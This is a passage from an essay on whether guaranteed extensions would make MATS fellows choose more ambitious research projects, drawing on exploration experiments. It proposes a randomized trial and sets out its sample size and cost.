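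| Same threat, with $2.50 for players cut off | 59% | 65% |

"Early" means the first ten periods, and the last column leaves out players whose game ended halfway.

Players in the third group lost nothing by failing early, and they explored the most. They also kept working during the unpaid first half, spending more time on their decisions than the fixed-wage group did. The threat of being cut off early removed almost all of the benefit. A small payment for players who were cut off restored some exploration, but the evidence that it helped them find the school was weaker.

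The fourth group most closely resembles fellows hoping for an extension. According to *Applying to MATS*, extension decisions depend on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones from the main phase. In the game, 82% of the threatened players passed the halfway test, close to the share of MATS fellows who continue. Players could pass it without exploring, and many seem to have done so. The high extension rate at MATS may likewise be partly due to fellows choosing safe projects.

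The threat harmed risk-averse players most, because they explored less under it and were less likely to find the school. A fellow with savings and a job to return to may be able to ignore a review that would worry someone whose rent depends on passing it.

Some players might have taken an unusual pay scheme as a hint that exploring was a good idea. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 more players two schemes and had them roll a die to determine which one they got. Of those who got the scheme that paid only for the second half, 69% ended at the school, compared with 39% of those paid for all 20 periods. The effect was smaller than before but still large.

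A simpler game shows how time and tolerance of failure can have some of the same effects. Thirty players looked for gold over two turns. One mountain yielded 100 nuggets half the time. The other had a 35% chance of being a mountain that yielded 100 nuggets every time, and otherwise it never yielded any.

Trying the uncertain mountain first brings in 35 nuggets on average instead of 50, a loss of 15. The player then knows which mountain is better, so the second turn is worth:

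(0.35 × 100) + (0.65 × 50) = 67.5 nuggets

That is 17.5 nuggets more than the known mountain pays. The overall gain from exploring is only 2.5 nuggets, and the uncertain mountain cost a little more to try, so exploring was a slightly bad deal for players paid for both turns. Nine of the 30 players explored when they were paid for both turns, and 24 of the same 30 explored when they were paid only for the second.

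A third turn would have added another 17.5 nuggets to the value of exploring. By this arithmetic, that would have made exploring worthwhile even for players whose early failures all counted against them. More time can therefore make up for less tolerance of failure, but only if players are sure of reaching the later turns. Neither time nor tolerance helps much when an idea is very unlikely to work. With a 5% chance that the uncertain mountain was good, only two players tried it first, even when the first turn didn't count.

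The lemonade game is much easier than research. A session took about an hour, players earned $24 on average, and the researchers had made sure that a better location existed. A fellow who abandons the mentor's suggestion has no assurance that a better project exists and may lack the experience to recognize one. The players also had no careers at stake, so the game can't measure the effect of job security.

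Huang, Jiang and Li registered *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (2025), a repeat of the lemonade experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

### A trial with guaranteed extensions

A fellowship could test the question directly by guaranteeing some fellows an extension before they choose a project. MATS is large enough to try this.

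On the first day, every fellow would write down three project ideas. MATS would then hold a lottery to give half of the fellows a written promise of a six-month extension, which they could lose only through misconduct or by not doing the work. The rest would apply for an extension under the usual rules. Everyone should know that the promises came from a lottery, for the same reason Ederer and Manso used a die. Otherwise, a fellow might read the promise as a sign of unusual talent or as an instruction to be ambitious.

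Mentors also need to know the result of the draw, because they often have the final say over the project. It would be best to draw lots for whole streams, because a mentor who had one fellow with a promise and one without might give the first fellow the harder of two planned projects. The trial would then record a large effect even though the stream's research had not changed. Streams in which the mentor has fixed the project before the term should be left out of the trial, since the promise would come too late to affect the choice.

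At the end of week 2, staff would write a half-page description of each project, without names or a timetable. Leaving out the timetable is important because a plan that runs into the following summer would give away the fellow's group. Three outside researchers would then estimate:

- how much the answer would matter if the project succeeded
- how likely the project is to succeed, given a year
- how many weeks a competent fellow would need

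The raters should score importance and difficulty separately, because a guarantee could lead fellows to choose harder projects that are no more useful. They should rate the three ideas from the first day in the same way, to show how ambitious each fellow was before the lottery.

MATS should also privately ask all fellows how likely they think an extension would be if all their experiments had failed by week 10. If fellows without a promise answer 90%, the promise barely changes a fellow's situation, and finding no effect would be weak evidence about whether security matters. The trial is a much stronger test if they answer 30%.

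About 18 months later, new raters would judge every fellow's work, including that of fellows who had published nothing. The guarantee could easily make projects more ambitious and results worse, particularly for newcomers whose part-time mentors can't rescue them from a bad idea.

A third group could help separate the effect of more time from that of financial security. These fellows would apply for extensions as usual, but anyone turned down would receive three months' stipend, about $23,000 at autumn 2026 rates. They would have no more research time than other fellows, but failure would be less of a financial risk. If they chose projects as ambitious as those of fellows with a guarantee, then fellows probably choose small projects partly because they worry about income, which a program could address fairly cheaply.

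### How many fellows the trial would need

The size of the trial depends mostly on how large an effect MATS wants to detect. Let *d* be the difference between the two groups' average ratings, measured in standard deviations, a standard unit of how much projects differ from one another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the total number of fellows is about:

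4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 31.4 ÷ *d*²

A difference of half a standard deviation would be like moving a middling project to about the 69th percentile. Detecting it takes about 125 fellows under ideal conditions. Real conditions change that number, and the adjustments here are guesses:

- If a third of the variation in ratings is just disagreement between raters, the trial needs about 188 fellows.
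- If the ideas from the first day predict a quarter of the remaining variation, that falls to about 141.
- Drawing lots for streams instead of individuals adds perhaps 20%, because fellows in a stream tend to have similar projects. That brings the total to about 170.

Suppose 72 of the 120 fellows in a cohort have enough say over their projects to take part. The table shows the same adjustments applied to other effects.

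| Effect of the guarantee (standard deviations) | Roughly comparable to | Fellows | Cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Removing the threat in the lemonade game | 43 | 1 |
| 0.5 | — | 170 | 3 |
| 0.25 | — | 680 | 10 |
| 0.075 | Doubling a tenured professor's grant | 7,500 | More than 100 |

Three cohorts take about a year under the new MATS schedule, so a trial of 170 fellows is feasible. It could not detect a small effect, and no trial of realistic size could detect one as small as the effect among tenured professors. But a guarantee that changes projects so little would hardly be worth paying for. The third group would add about 85 fellows and extend the trial into a second year.

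Most of the 85 fellows with a guarantee would have received an extension anyway, so the trial would cost less than 85 extensions. If 20% to 25% of them would otherwise have left, MATS would pay for about 17 to 21 additional extensions. At up to $94,000 each, these would cost $1.6 million to $2 million. Paying three months' stipend to the same number of rejected fellows would cost $400,000 to $500,000.

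Even a well-run trial would leave out people who never apply because ten weeks is too short for their research. Myers and Tham think a grant's design probably matters more because it affects who applies than because it changes how recipients behave. MATS could look for this effect by advertising guaranteed extensions for one cohort, then having raters compare the project ideas in its applications with those from the cohorts before and after, without knowing which cohort each came from. Applicants change from term to term for many other reasons, so only a large difference would be convincing.
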